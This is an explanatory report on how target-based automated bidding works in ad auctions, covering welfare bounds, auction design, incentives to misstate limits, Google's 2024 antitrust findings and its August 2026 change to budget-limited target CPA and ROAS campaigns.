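Automated markets can also give ad space to the wrong advertisers. In an example adapted from Deng and colleagues (2021), a café and a restaurant each have a target of $10 per order and no budget limit. The platform sells the day's ad space in two second-price auctions, one for lunch and one for the evening.

| | Lunch | Evening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders the café would get | 100 | 1 |
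| Orders the restaurant would get | 0 | 100 |

The best result is 200 orders, with lunch going to the café and the evening to the restaurant. The café has no rival at lunch, so it gets its 100 orders for free and has $1,000 left to spend. The restaurant bids its target in the evening, which is $1,000 for 100 orders. The café outbids it and pays $1,000 for one more order. The café now has 101 orders at an average of $9.90, which is within its target. The restaurant gets nothing, because winning the evening would take more than its target of $10 per order.

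This is the only possible outcome under Li and Tang's definition, as long as the platform allows multipliers above 100. If the restaurant won any of the evening, the café would have money left over and would raise its bid until the restaurant could not afford to win. The restaurant can keep the evening under a looser definition that lets the café stop raising its bid when that no longer wins it anything.

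In second-price auctions, the total value is at least half of the best possible. Each conversion is counted at its advertiser's target, so an order is worth $10 here. Bidders with only a target never bid below it, so when an ad goes to an advertiser other than the one that values it most, the winner pays at least what the ad was worth to that other advertiser. The value lost in these auctions is therefore no more than the winners' payments. Since no advertiser pays more in total than the value it receives, the value lost is at most the value delivered.

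When advertisers have budgets, researchers prove the same bound for liquid welfare, which counts an advertiser's value only up to its budget. The bound also holds for the generalised second-price auction if every advertiser bids uniformly, and Dütting and colleagues prove it for pages where one shop can win several places. If bidders can vary their multipliers from one auction to the next, the bound is not guaranteed for the generalised second-price auction. According to the survey, bidders' learning rules can preserve the bound of one half in second-price auctions even when the market never settles.

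These results measure value by advertisers' stated targets. If an advertiser sets its target higher than a conversion is worth to it, the market can score well on this measure while the advertiser loses money.

The café's advantage in the evening also explains why a bidder with a target can beat a profit maximiser who values a conversion just as much. Suppose an order is worth $10 to both. In a second-price auction, the profit maximiser bids $10 for every order. A bidder with a $10 target can bid $25 if it has bought enough cheap orders elsewhere. It then wins every order the two compete for and uses up its savings from the cheap orders. In a first-price auction, the profit maximiser has to bid less than $10 to make any profit, so it loses to a uniform bidder that bids its target.

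### Changing the auction to recover the value

Platforms can reduce the possible loss by changing the auction. The table shows what share of the best possible total several designs guarantee when advertisers have targets but no budgets.

| Auction | Conditions | Guaranteed share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second-price or VCG | Uniform bids | 50% |
| VCG with boosts equal to each bidder's value | Platform knows the values | 67% |
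| VCG with reserve prices | Platform's estimates are 90–100% of the true values | 91% |
| VCG with reserve prices and boosts | Same | 95% |
| Random choice between close bids | Two bidders | About 53% |
| Same, but winners pay their own bids | Two bidders | About 56% |
| First-price | Uniform bids | 100% |
| First-price | Any bids | 50% |

A boost is an amount that the platform adds to a bidder's score and subtracts from its price if it wins. Deng and colleagues prove that boosts equal to c times the ad's value to each bidder guarantee at least (c + 1)/(c + 2) of the best total. When c is 1, the restaurant's evening score rises from $1,000 to $2,000, while the café's boost is only $10. The café would have to pay $1,990 for the evening, which it can't afford. If its lunch orders were worth $2,000 instead of $1,000, it could still afford the evening, and the market would deliver 67% of the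 best total. Larger boosts improve the guarantee but reduce the platform's revenue, which approaches zero as c grows.

Deng and colleagues also simulated boosts, using made-up budgets and targets with auction data from a search engine. In VCG auctions, the best boosts of this kind raised total value by 2.3% and revenue by 1.7%. Revenue fell at first and recovered once the bidders had adjusted. Boosts based on a ranking of the advertisers in each auction raised value by up to 8.2% and revenue by up to 7.1%. However, that ranking came from the best possible allocation, which a real platform would not know.

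A reserve price removes the savings that pay for the wasteful purchases. If the platform estimates that the café's lunch orders are worth $900 and sets that as the reserve, the café no longer has $1,000 to spare. Buying both lots would cost it $1,900 for orders worth $1,010, so the restaurant wins the evening.

Randomised auctions sometimes give the ad slot to the second-highest bidder if the top two bids are close. The improvement for two bidders is small. The survey lists as an open problem whether any randomised auction can beat 50% for every fixed number of bidders without prior information about values.

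First-price auctions deliver the best total if everyone bids uniformly. The café then pays $1,000 for lunch, the most its target allows. But it can win more orders by bidding non-uniformly. If it bids close to zero at lunch and $1,005 in the evening, it gets all 101 orders within its target, and the total falls back to about half of the best possible. If some bidders are profit maximisers, the guarantee for first-price auctions with arbitrary bids drops to about 46%. Budgets also weaken the case for enforcing uniform bids, because a bidder may have to choose between winning nothing and exceeding its budget. With n bidders, the guarantee can then be as low as 1/n.

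### When it pays to misstate a limit

An advertiser that knows how the market responds might do better by giving its software a false limit. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* models this as a two-stage game in which advertisers first state their limits and their bidders then reach an equilibrium. Stating a different limit can therefore change the prices the advertiser faces.

The paper gives an example with two advertisers, four second-price auctions and no targets. The table shows what each ad is worth to each advertiser.

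| | Ad 1 | Ad 2 | Ad 3 | Ad 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertiser A | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| Advertiser B | $1 | $20 | $25 | $100 |

A has a budget of $20 and B has $49. If both state their budgets truthfully, one equilibrium has multipliers of 0.7 for A and 0.91 for B. A wins ads 1 and 2, which are worth $42.10 to it, for $19.11. If A instead states a budget of $10, one equilibrium has multipliers of 1 for A and about 0.22 for B. A then wins the first three ads, worth $72.10 to it, for $10. B can't win back ad 3 because ads 3 and 4 together would cost it $50, which is more than its budget.

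However, this second outcome is also an equilibrium when A states its true budget. The example shows that A can get a better outcome when it states a lower budget, but not that A needs to lie to get it.

Li and Tang find a similar effect with targets. In their simulated market, an advertiser lowers its target CPA and gets more value because its rivals respond. The advertiser shares one ad with a tied rival. When the advertiser lowers its bid, the rival also lowers its own to avoid having to buy the whole ad, and a third bidder follows. A fourth bidder now pays less and uses the savings to bid higher elsewhere. This makes other ads more expensive for the first rival, which gives up part of the shared ad to stay within its target. An advertiser would need to know a lot about its competitors to plan this.

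Whether an advertiser gains by misreporting its target also depends on which equilibria it compares. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, point out that the earlier definition compares the worst outcome of telling the truth with the best outcome of lying. They instead compare the worst outcomes of both, as a cautious advertiser might, or the best outcomes of both, as an optimistic one might. They prove that under either comparison, understating a target CPA never benefits the advertiser in second-price auctions. The result holds for any number of advertisers if bidders can vary their multipliers, and for two advertisers if they bid uniformly.

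This is reassuring for an advertiser that cannot predict which equilibrium will occur. However, the proof for varying multipliers uses equilibria in which winners place unlimited bids, and real bidders may never reach these. The results also don't cover budgets or overstated targets. Overstating its target could make the advertiser exceed its true one.

In first-price auctions with uniform bidding, an advertiser does best by stating its true target. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* notes that the advertiser might still gain by splitting its campaign into several with different limits. The same paper finds that in auctions that don't enforce uniform bidding, advertisers have less incentive to misstate a limit when competition is intense for every ad.

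None of these papers shows that one advertiser's looser target leads its rivals to loosen theirs, but it could. Suppose a competitor's looser target raises the price of the pizzeria's cheapest 100 orders from $4 to $7. With a $10 target, the pizzeria now gets 180 orders instead of 210. To get all 210, it would have to raise its target to $11.43. The 30 orders it recovers would cost $20 each, so raising the target makes sense only if an order is worth at least that much or the pizzeria cares mainly about volume.

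If every advertiser raised its target by 20%, nobody would gain any orders. In a market with only targets and no reserve prices, all bids and prices would rise by 20% and the same advertisers would win. The extra money would go to the platform.

### Reserve prices once the targets are in

The platform can also respond to advertisers' limits. In the single-bidder model of Mehta and Perlroth, it does best with no reserve price once the bidder has a target. With several bidders, reserve prices can raise its revenue even after advertisers have set their targets. Without reserve prices, the platform earns $1,000 from the café and nothing from the restaurant. With a reserve price of $900 in each auction, the café buys only lunch, the restaurant buys the evening, and the platform earns at least $1,800. Neither advertiser pays more than its target. The platform gains because the evening goes to an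 advertiser that can turn it into 100 orders.

According to the survey, if every advertiser's target binds and budgets do not, the platform's revenue equals the total value of the conversions at the stated targets. A reserve price can therefore raise revenue by moving ads to advertisers that value them more, but a reserve price so high that ads go unsold lowers it.

For a market with several bidders, Mehta and Perlroth prove that a profit-seeking advertiser who distrusts the platform still prefers a target to a fixed bid, provided the platform can set a separate reserve price for each search and advertiser. They do not work out the best reserve prices for such a market. Distrust can also reduce an honest platform's revenue. An advertiser that expects the platform to drop its reserve price will choose a lower target, and may buy very little if the platform keeps the reserve it announced. In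 their single-bidder model, an honest platform facing this distrust would do better to announce no reserve price.

### When better predictions lower the total

Badanidiyuru shows that predicting conversions more precisely can fail to improve how well a platform's market works, even when the old and new predictions are both correct on average. In his example, one advertiser has a target of $10, another has a target of $1, and the platform runs four second-price auctions. The table shows each advertiser's true chance of a conversion.

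| | Auction 1 | Auction 2 | Auction 3 | Auction 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 advertiser | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| $1 advertiser | 8% | 30% | 3% | 70% |

The old model cannot distinguish auction 1 from auction 2, or auction 3 from auction 4, so it predicts the average for each pair. The $10 advertiser wins the first pair and the $1 advertiser wins the second. The expected conversions are worth $3.23 when valued at the advertisers' targets. With the new model, which predicts each auction separately, the $10 advertiser wins only auction 1, and the total value falls by 6.2% to $3.03. Revenue falls by the same amount because both advertisers spend exactly what their targets allow.

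Expected conversions rise from 0.98 to 1.23. Even so, total value falls because the new winner of auction 2 is more likely to get a conversion but has a much lower target.

Badanidiyuru proves that finer predictions cannot reduce revenue or total value in first-price auctions with targets, uniform bids and no budgets. In that setting, each ad slot goes to the advertiser with the highest predicted value, so splitting a group of searches lets the platform match each part at least as well as before. Budgets remove this guarantee, and in one of his examples revenue falls by 16.8%. For profit maximisers without budgets, VCG guarantees that total value won't fall, but revenue can. The examples are constructed, so they don't show how often finer predictions reduce revenue or value in practice, but they are a good reason to test a new prediction model in the whole market before relying on its accuracy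 scores.

### Evidence from real markets

The results so far come from proofs, constructed examples and simulations, which show what can happen. Nobody appears to have measured how much value real markets lose. The survey mentions a study of Google's ad exchange in which some buyers behaved as though they required a minimum return on spending, which supports one of the models' main assumptions.

Experiments that would settle this are difficult to run. If a platform tries a new auction rule on half of its searches, each bidder's target still covers both halves, so bids also change in the half meant to serve as the control. Li and Tang simulated such tests and found biases that were hard to predict. They also note that in November 2021 Google moved its AdSense auctions for content, video and games to first-price payment but left search and shopping unchanged. They guess at the reasons, but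 the change alone doesn't show that their theory is right.

There is better evidence that a platform can raise the prices advertisers pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* summarises the August 2024 ruling that Google had unlawfully monopolised the markets for general search and general search text ads. The Justice Department's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of slides, quotes the opinion. The court found that Google had used its monopoly power by "charging supracompetitive prices for general search text ads", meaning prices above competitive levels, and that the increases were substantial and profitable. It also found that the product's quality had declined, because advertisers received less information about the searches that triggered their ads and could no longer opt out of keyword matching.

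PPC Land reports that the court described "pricing knobs" that Google used to raise prices in small steps, so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations. Closing slides from the Department of Justice quote Varian, Google's chief economist, who agreed under questioning that a monopolist could influence an auction's outcome by changing its algorithm, though his answer does not establish that Google did so.

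These findings concern the price of text ads, not how Google's software bids for advertisers. But when an advertiser sets a target, a price increase can show up as fewer orders rather than a higher average cost per order. If every price in the four-tier example rises by 5%, the pizzeria's bidder still averages $10 per order but gets about 200 orders instead of 210. The pizzeria spends about $100 less, so the platform earns less from it. If the increases were profitable overall, many advertisers probably responded differently, for example by keeping high manual bids or raising their targets and budgets.

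An advertiser that checks only its cost per order would miss such an increase. To detect one, it would have to notice the lost orders and rule out other causes, such as weaker demand or a new competitor. The court's later decision on remedies did not make this much easier, because it did not require Google to share detailed data on individual searches with advertisers, according to The Current, a trade publication.

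## Google's August 2026 change to budget-limited campaigns

With a budget of $600 and a target of $10 per order, the pizzeria does best by buying the cheapest orders available, which gets it 120 orders at an average of $5. Until August 2026, most of Google's target-based campaigns worked roughly this way when they were limited by their budgets. Google then changed its software so that these campaigns aim for their targets even when they could beat them.

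Google announced the change on June 15 in *Bidding and Budgeting Updates to Scale Your Growth*, which also introduced two features for finding new customers and handling busy periods. A tool for reviewing targets appeared in advertisers' accounts on July 6. The rollout began on August 17, and Google expected it to take a few weeks, but it finished on August 27, as Schwartz reported in *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27* (2026).

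### From the cheapest conversions to the target

PPC Land's *Google says targets become the efficiency lever in budget capped campaigns* includes a Google sales slide that gives the clearest account of the old behaviour. When a campaign was short of budget, the system lowered its bids to make the money last, which made conversions cheaper. Missing some auctions this way is usually the right choice for a fixed budget, but Google presents it as a problem because the campaign could have won them with higher bids. The pizzeria passes up orders at $20 so it can buy more at $4 and $10. It loses out only if the $20 orders are worth more than the cheaper ones in some way that its conversion values don't record.

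Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a target CPA of $10 that has been averaging $5. After August 17, its average moves closer to $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target. The pizzeria with a $600 budget is in the same position. If its average cost rises to $10, it gets 60 orders for its budget instead of 120.

The table compares the two systems at several budgets in the four-tier example, assuming that the new one reaches the target exactly.

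| Daily budget | Orders before | Average cost before | Orders after | Average cost after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $600 | 120 | $5.00 | 60 | $10.00 |
| $1,200 | 165 | $7.27 | 120 | $10.00 |
| $1,800 | 195 | $9.23 | 180 | $10.00 |
| $2,100 | 210 | $10.00 | 210 | $10.00 |

Doubling the budget from $600 to $1,200 brought the pizzeria 45 more orders under the old system, at $13.33 each, and brings 60 more under the new one, at $10 each. Raising the budget looks like a better deal than before only because the pizzeria now gets fewer orders for its first $600. At every budget below $2,100, it gets fewer orders than it used to.

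### Which campaigns it covers

The change applies to search, shopping, travel, Demand Gen and Performance Max campaigns, the last of which run across all of Google's channels. It covers Target CPA and Target ROAS, and in Demand Gen also Target CPC, which aims for an average cost per click. Hotel and display campaigns already worked the new way. App campaigns and two kinds of video campaign keep the old behaviour. When campaigns share a limited budget, the change affects all of them.

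The change affects a campaign of a covered type only if the campaign has a target, is limited by its budget, and is beating its target. Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, set out these conditions in an interview published on August 12, according to PPC Land (2026). When the interviewer, Greg Finn, asked about a campaign with a target of $100 whose conversions cost $125, Marvin said the change would not help it because the software was already trying to reach the target. The direct effect of the change is therefore to raise the cost of conversions in some campaigns and to lower it in none.

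*Google's August 17 Bidding Change* (Bharadwaj, 2026) reports that Finn had earlier found Google's explanation hard to follow. Marvin had said that nothing would change for campaigns with enough budget, and that budget-limited campaigns would start to behave like them. Finn concluded that either Google had two different systems or the explanation was untrue.

The two statements are compatible, however, because the software could calculate each bid as though the budget were unlimited, then skip enough auctions to stay within the real budget. As in the throttled campaign described earlier, the pizzeria would bid $25 per order, enter two sevenths of the auctions, and get 60 orders at $10 each. A pizzeria with a budget of $2,100 would notice no difference.

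This would also answer Kirk Williams, an advertiser quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies Smart Bidding Update After Advertiser Concerns*, who asked whether Google was building a system that would "choose to be dumber when limited by budget". The software would only have to stop favouring cheap conversions, which would have the same result for the pizzeria as looking for bad ones.

### Google's case for the change

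Google's main argument is that the change makes costs more predictable. Under the old system, an advertiser that raised the budget of a campaign averaging $5 per conversion could not tell what the next conversions would cost, because the average moved from $5 towards the campaign's target. Marvin said that this had confused and frustrated advertisers. Under the new system, the budget controls how much a campaign spends, and the target controls its average cost per conversion.

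Aaron Levy of the advertising software company Optmyzr gave a more extreme example of the old volatility. A campaign has a target of $12 per conversion and an actual cost of $8. When the advertiser doubles the budget, the cost jumps to $16. This would be a fault, but it doesn't justify spending $12 per conversion at the smaller budget. A bidder that treated $12 as a firm ceiling would also have prevented the jump.

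Google also stresses what it isn't doing. It does not edit anyone's target or budget, and it says that the change does not directly increase spending. For the affected campaigns this is almost true by definition, since a campaign that already uses its whole budget has nothing more to spend. (Google did suggest larger budgets as one way to respond.)

Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce, an Austrian company that manages Google ads for retailers, offered a different defence. He argued that the old software had been too conservative and kept to the safest auctions when others would also have met the target. That is a good argument for an advertiser willing to spend more. With a fixed budget, however, entering more expensive auctions means giving up cheaper ones, so exploring helps only if the software had been overlooking some cheap conversions. In that case, a campaign's cost per conversion should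 fall when the software starts to explore, but Google told advertisers to expect it to rise.

In the July podcast *Google's Smart Bidding Change*, Ryan and Scharmüller discussed slides from Google's sales material in which an advertiser raises its budget from 200 to 1,000 and its return stays exactly the same. Ryan said this was not credible because returns diminish as spending grows. As the table above shows, the average return can stay constant, but only if the campaign does worse than it could at the smaller budgets.

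### A ceiling becomes an instruction

Many advertisers had treated the target as the most they would pay. Measured, a company that sells advertising measurement, argued in August that Google had turned this maximum into an instruction to reach that amount, according to PPC Land's *Google today forces overperforming CPAs up across 5 campaign types* (2026).

Bharadwaj reports that Chris Ridley asked Marvin about a client who wanted to pay between $30 and $50 per conversion. The client's campaign had a target of $50 as an upper limit and was averaging $35. Ridley asked whether the cost would now rise towards $50. Marvin replied that the campaign would perform more consistently towards $50, and that an advertiser who wanted $35 should enter $35.

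Google could fairly say that an advertiser with a $10 target and a $5 average wasn't getting what it had asked for. But Google had left this arrangement in place for years, and some advertisers had built their accounts around it. Joey Bidner, a freelance Google Ads manager, said some of his best accounts used loose targets on purpose, to give the software room to explore and find new customers. Jack Carr similarly said that budgets had been a way to keep campaigns efficient.

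Ryan described a client for whom the change could be expensive. The client measures sales with its own software, which credits fewer of them to Google's ads than Google does. A campaign that beat its ROAS target in Google's reports only broke even in the client's records. If the reported return fell to the target, the client would lose money on every sale, even though Google's reports would show the campaign meeting its target.

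### The Bid Target Adjustment Tool

The tool that appeared on July 6 lists the campaigns the change is likely to affect. For each one, it shows the current target, recent performance and a recommended target based on that performance. Advertisers can accept the recommendation with one click. Google makes no recommendation for campaigns with fewer than seven conversions because it considers the data too unreliable.

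Google notified advertisers if a campaign with an affected strategy had run short of budget at any time in the previous 12 months. The recommendations use more recent data, so some advertisers received the notice and then found no campaigns to adjust.

For the pizzeria, the tool would suggest a target of about $5. This works at first, because 120 orders for $600 meets both the new target and the budget. The advertiser could also choose a figure in between, such as $7, at which the $600 would buy about 86 orders.

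Rob Johnston, a marketing consultant, pointed out to Bidner a drawback of setting targets to match recent performance. A loose target let the software adapt when prices changed, but somebody has to adjust a tight one. If the cheapest 100 orders rose from $4 to $6 each, the pizzeria would have bought all of them for its $600 under the old system with a $10 target, but with a $5 target it would buy nothing.

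The remaining option for a fixed budget is Maximize conversions, which has no target. At the original prices, it should get the pizzeria its 120 orders again, but it would still spend $600 a day if prices tripled. Before August, an advertiser could ask for as many orders as $600 would buy at an average of no more than $10 each, and none of the settings Google now suggests does quite the same thing.

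### How far performance fell

The best evidence that the change did what Google said comes from Smarter Ecommerce. Rijo (2026), in *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds*, reports that the company's median budget-limited campaign had been beating its ROAS target by about 20% and was roughly on target within three weeks of August 17. If targets and spending stayed the same, conversion value would have fallen by about 17%, a substantial loss but much smaller than the one in Google's example.

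Ryan and Scharmüller, who presented the figures in October, concluded that Google had diagnosed the problem correctly but that the adjustment was much faster than advertisers had been led to expect. Ryan himself had told advertisers in early August that the date would not bring an abrupt change.

Raising the target also closes the gap between actual and target ROAS. Google had advised advertisers to raise their ROAS targets to match recent performance, and doing so would move a campaign from 20% above target to exactly on target with no loss. The median therefore shows that the surplus disappeared, but not how much of it was lost revenue. The data cover Smarter Ecommerce's clients, who are mostly retailers. The three weeks also include September 1, when Google began moving some search campaigns to AI Max, a setting that can show ads for a wider range of searches.

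Amsive's *Google Changed the Rules on tCPA and tROAS* (2026) has the most detailed figures for the first week. Amsive, a marketing agency, compared August 17–23 with the average of the previous three weeks across hundreds of campaigns from dozens of advertisers. It excluded accounts with major changes in tracking or structure. In search campaigns, the cost per click rose by 4%, the conversion rate fell by 15% and the cost per conversion rose by 21%.

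Nearly all of that increase comes from the fall in the conversion rate, which is the least reliable figure so soon after the event. Amsive published its analysis five days after the week ended, and Google warns in *Tips on measuring Smart Bidding performance* that late conversions make recent results look worse than they are. If 15% of that week's conversions were still missing, they would account for the whole fall. Amsive says it will watch the figures as more data come in, but it does not describe a correction for late conversions.

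The 21% increase also seems to include effects other than the bidding change. Search campaigns with a target CPA stayed fairly close to their earlier performance, so much of the increase must have come from elsewhere. Conversion rates also fell sharply and cost per conversion rose in campaigns that were not limited by budget, which Google said it would not change. In campaigns with a target ROAS, the return fell by 32%, but this group was small. The rollout continued until August 27, so some campaigns may still have been on the old system during the week Amsive measured.

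Both companies earn money by managing advertising, so they have an interest in showing that such changes need expert attention. They also acknowledge the limits of their analyses, and Amsive says its analysis does not prove that the update caused the changes. Google does not appear to have published its own results, and Smarter Ecommerce's October figures seem to be the latest available as of early December 2026.

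### Two readings of the missed auctions

Google reports how often an ad failed to appear because the campaign's budget was too low (impression share lost to budget) and how often because its Ad Rank was too low (impression share lost to rank). These figures can be used to check how the software's bids changed, but the two companies found opposite trends.

Amsive found that budget-limited search campaigns lost less to budget and more to rank after August 17. *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Ryan found the reverse. Ryan said the old system had lowered bids so far that most budget-limited campaigns were losing auctions on rank, and that this pattern was now reversing.

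Ryan's result is what one would expect from the sales slide. When the pizzeria bids $10 per order, competitors outbid it for everything priced at $20 or more, so it loses mainly on rank. If it bids $25 and skips five sevenths of the auctions, it loses mainly because of its budget.

Amsive's result could still be correct for its own clients. It had reviewed their targets before August 17 and changed some of them. A lower target CPA or a higher target ROAS reduces the software's bids, which would shift losses from budget to rank. Rivals may also have raised their bids, since many other budget-limited campaigns were changing in the same week. Higher rival bids would explain why Amsive's budget-limited campaigns lost more on rank even though they paid more per click.

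Amsive's figures also cover one week of search campaigns, before the rollout was complete, while Ryan's charts run into September and come from a company that works with retailers. Amsive notes that campaigns can gain or lose Google's budget-limited label from week to week, so the group may contain different campaigns before and after the change. Tracking a fixed set of campaigns whose targets never changed would settle the question, but neither company has published that comparison.

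### Who gained

The two companies do agree that budget-limited campaigns paid more per click after the change and that campaigns with money to spare paid less. In Smarter Ecommerce's data, one British homeware retailer's cost per click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week. According to Ryan, budget-limited campaigns had been buying a large pool of cheap clicks, which then became available to everyone else.

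The four-tier example shows where these clicks come from. With a bid of $10, the pizzeria wins all 100 of the $4 orders. If it bids $25 in two sevenths of the auctions, it wins only about 29 of them and leaves the other 71 to its rivals. It also wins about 17 orders at $20, which it did not win with the $10 bid. Overall, its rivals can win 60 more orders than before, most of them cheap.

Amsive's campaigns with spare budget got more clicks at a lower price, but a smaller share of them led to conversions, and each conversion cost more. Late conversions may also explain part of this, so it is too early to say whether these advertisers gained anything beyond cheaper clicks. Schwartz's conclusion that the change had improved the system for everyone except budget-limited advertisers is therefore too generous on the present evidence.

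According to Ryan and Scharmüller, advertisers that the change did not affect raised their ROAS targets anyway. Raising a target lowers an advertiser's bids and leaves more of the cheap clicks to others, so some of these advertisers may have missed a chance to buy those clicks.

Google probably gained too, even if no budget-limited campaign spent more. The pizzeria still pays $600 but gets 60 fewer orders, and Google can sell the clicks that would have led to those orders to other advertisers. Google's gain depends on whether those advertisers have money left to spend, and Google has not published a figure.

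### What Google has not explained

Google has stated the new system's goal but not its method. Ryan and Scharmüller point out that, with a fixed budget, a campaign's return can be lowered only by paying more for each click or by buying clicks that are less likely to lead to a sale or that lead to smaller ones. Suppose the pizzeria pays 25 cents a click and 5% of clicks lead to an order, so each order costs $5. That cost rises to $10 if the price of a click doubles to 50 cents, or if the price stays the same and only 2.5% of clicks lead to an order.

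Optmyzr suggests how advertisers could tell these explanations apart. If the software is only bidding more, the cost per click should rise while the mix of searches and customers stays similar. If it is entering different auctions, the searches, locations, devices or conversion rates should change. If its pacing has changed, spending could shift to different times of day.

The higher click prices in budget-limited campaigns point to higher bids. Marvin has also said that campaigns with unchanged targets may enter different auctions than before, so the software may be both raising bids and changing which auctions it enters. The difference matters because advertisers can easily see in a report that they are paying more for the same customers, but may not notice a shift towards worse leads until the sales team tries to call them.

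Google's most recent comment on how its bids work came on October 15, when product manager Tal Akabas said that changing the target of a steady campaign changes its bids in proportion and does not make the software start learning again (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period*). This fits the earlier formula, in which the bid is proportional to the target. If the pizzeria halved its target to $5, its bid per order would fall at once from $25 to $12.50. But the remark doesn't explain how the software decides which auctions to skip when the budget can't cover them all, and that decision largely determines how many conversions a budget-limited campaign gets.

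## How platforms move advertisers from cost targets towards volume

Since August, the obvious option for an advertiser who has a fixed Google budget and wants the cheapest conversions has been to drop the target and use Maximize conversions. Google also offers ways to loosen a target without removing it. Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT steer new advertisers towards volume too, since a campaign with no target usually gets a volume strategy. However, Google and OpenAI have both made targets more prominent in 2026.

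### The menu since 2021

Before 2021, Google listed four strategies for search advertisers who wanted conversions, two with targets and two without. Thavornvanit (2021), a product manager at Google, explained in *A change to how Smart Bidding strategies are organized* that advertisers found it hard to tell which one suited them. Google therefore made the targets optional. An advertiser chose Maximize conversions or Maximize conversion value, then entered a target CPA or target ROAS or left the field blank.

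The new menu appeared that July. In *Updates to how Smart Bidding strategies are organized*, Thavornvanit (2021) said the merged strategies would bid exactly as the old ones had. But advertisers had previously chosen by name between strategies with and without a target, and now they could end up without a target by skipping a field.

Microsoft made almost the same change for new campaigns on August 4, 2025, and also wanted to reduce confusion, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft consolidates bidding strategies* (2025). Microsoft kept the separate target strategies for existing campaigns and portfolios.

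Ten months later, in June 2026, Google reversed the merger and began listing Target CPA and Target ROAS as separate strategies again. Google's *Changes to how Smart Bidding strategies are organized for Search campaigns* calls this "purely a visual change". In a post for software developers, Google (2026) said that bidding would stay the same and that the new labels would distinguish "volume-focused and target-focused goals".

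The same post describes how budget-limited campaigns have behaved since August 17. The new menu labels did not change any bids, but they seem to have prepared for the change in behaviour. "Maximize conversions with a Target CPA" described the old behaviour fairly, but would be misleading for software that passes up cheaper conversions to reach its target.

### What a campaign gets without a target

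| Campaign | Strategy if the advertiser sets no target | How to limit the average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Performance Max | Maximize conversions | Add a target CPA or target ROAS |
| Google, search | Whichever targetless strategy the advertiser picks | Pick Target CPA or Target ROAS |
| Meta, most campaigns | Highest volume | Choose a cost cap or minimum ROAS |
| TikTok, search | Maximum Delivery | Fill in the optional cost field |
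| ChatGPT Ads, eligible new ad groups | Maximize results | Choose Target CPA or Target CPC |

Google's *Ads Success Guide* describes the target in Performance Max as an addition to the Maximize conversions strategy. For search campaigns, the set-up menu now lists strategies with and without targets side by side, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads appears to separate Target CPA and Target ROAS bidding strategies*.

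Meta's *Budget*, a guide for developers who advertise games on Facebook, calls highest volume the default, and Jon Loomer Digital's glossary of Meta terms says it usually is. TikTok's *Abilitazione di Pubblicazione massima per le campagne di ricerca* says that TikTok applies Maximum Delivery when advertisers leave the cost field blank. OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy* says that ChatGPT Ads preselects this strategy and does not guarantee any particular cost or return.

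PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups* (2026) argues that this default matters more than a similar default on an older platform. OpenAI opened its ad-buying tool to all US businesses only in May 2026, so few advertisers know what a conversion there should cost. Those who don't want automated bidding also have to change the setting in every new ad group, because OpenAI describes no way to change it for a whole account.

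It is unclear how many advertisers keep a volume strategy only because it is the default. Defaults strongly affect other decisions, such as saving for a pension, but nobody appears to have published an experiment on advertisers' choice of bidding strategy. Agencies that set up campaigns every day probably notice the setting more often than small business owners do. Platforms could easily measure the effect by changing the default for a random group of new advertisers.

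### When the budget is the only limit

A volume strategy bids like the earlier bidder that had only a budget. It is riskiest for the advertiser when a target would have stopped the spending before the budget ran out. If the pizzeria has a budget of $3,000 and a target of $10 per order, it buys 210 orders for $2,100 and keeps the other $900. With Maximize conversions, it spends the $900 on 30 more orders at $30 each, and its average cost per order rises to $12.50.

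A volume strategy also keeps spending when prices rise. Suppose the pizzeria has a budget of $2,100 and every price goes up by half. With a target of $10 per order, it would cut its spending to about $1,575 and get about 158 orders. With Maximize conversions, it would still spend $2,100 and get 175 orders at an average of $12 each.

An advertiser with a target may have set its budget far above what it expects to spend. Google's *About Maximize conversions bidding* warns that switching such a campaign to Maximize conversions could increase its spending significantly. Google advises judging Maximize conversions campaigns with the budget simulator rather than the report on impressions lost to budget, because the strategy is meant to spend the full budget.

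The other platforms are just as direct about the risk. Meta describes its uncapped strategy to developers as giving "No control over your cost". TikTok says that a larger budget will often raise the cost per result, and suggests that advertisers concerned about this switch to a cost cap.

Google says that its Maximize conversions software bids to get the most conversions for the money, but the instruction doesn't require it to stop when the remaining conversions cost more than they are worth. In an article about Google's restored labels, PPC Land (2026) argues that the strategy's first aim is to spend the budget and that conversions are only a means to that end. This goes too far, because software that only had to spend $600 could buy 20 orders at $30 each even if more were available for the same money.

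### Permission to fall below a target

Advertisers can also keep a target and let the software miss it by up to a set amount. Google's Smart Bidding Exploration, announced in May 2025, allows this for campaigns with a target ROAS. Google's *About Smart Bidding Exploration* says advertisers can choose a tolerance between 5% and 30%.

The feature is meant to test searches whose value isn't yet known. Rijo (2026) explains in *Target ROAS tolerance* that a strict target makes the software bid cautiously, so searches with no record of conversions rarely build one. Google gives the example of a mortgage lender that does well on searches such as "home loan" but may be missing customers who search in other ways. The feature bids more for some of the searches that the lender's existing settings already cover, without adding keywords.

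In Google's example, a campaign with a target return of 200% and a tolerance of 10% aims for 180%, or $1.80 of sales per dollar of advertising instead of $2. According to Rijo, Google expects actual results to be within about 15% of the reduced target, which would allow a return as low as 153%.

The allowed cost rises by a larger percentage than the return falls. A 10% tolerance lets the software spend 11% more for each dollar of sales, and a 30% tolerance lets it spend 43% more.

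Suppose the pizzeria's orders bring in $30 each and it has a target ROAS of 300%, or $10 of advertising per order. With a tolerance of 10%, it can spend an average of $11.11 per order. If the software raised every bid, the pizzeria would get about 12 more orders, but each would cost $30 in advertising, as much as it brought in.

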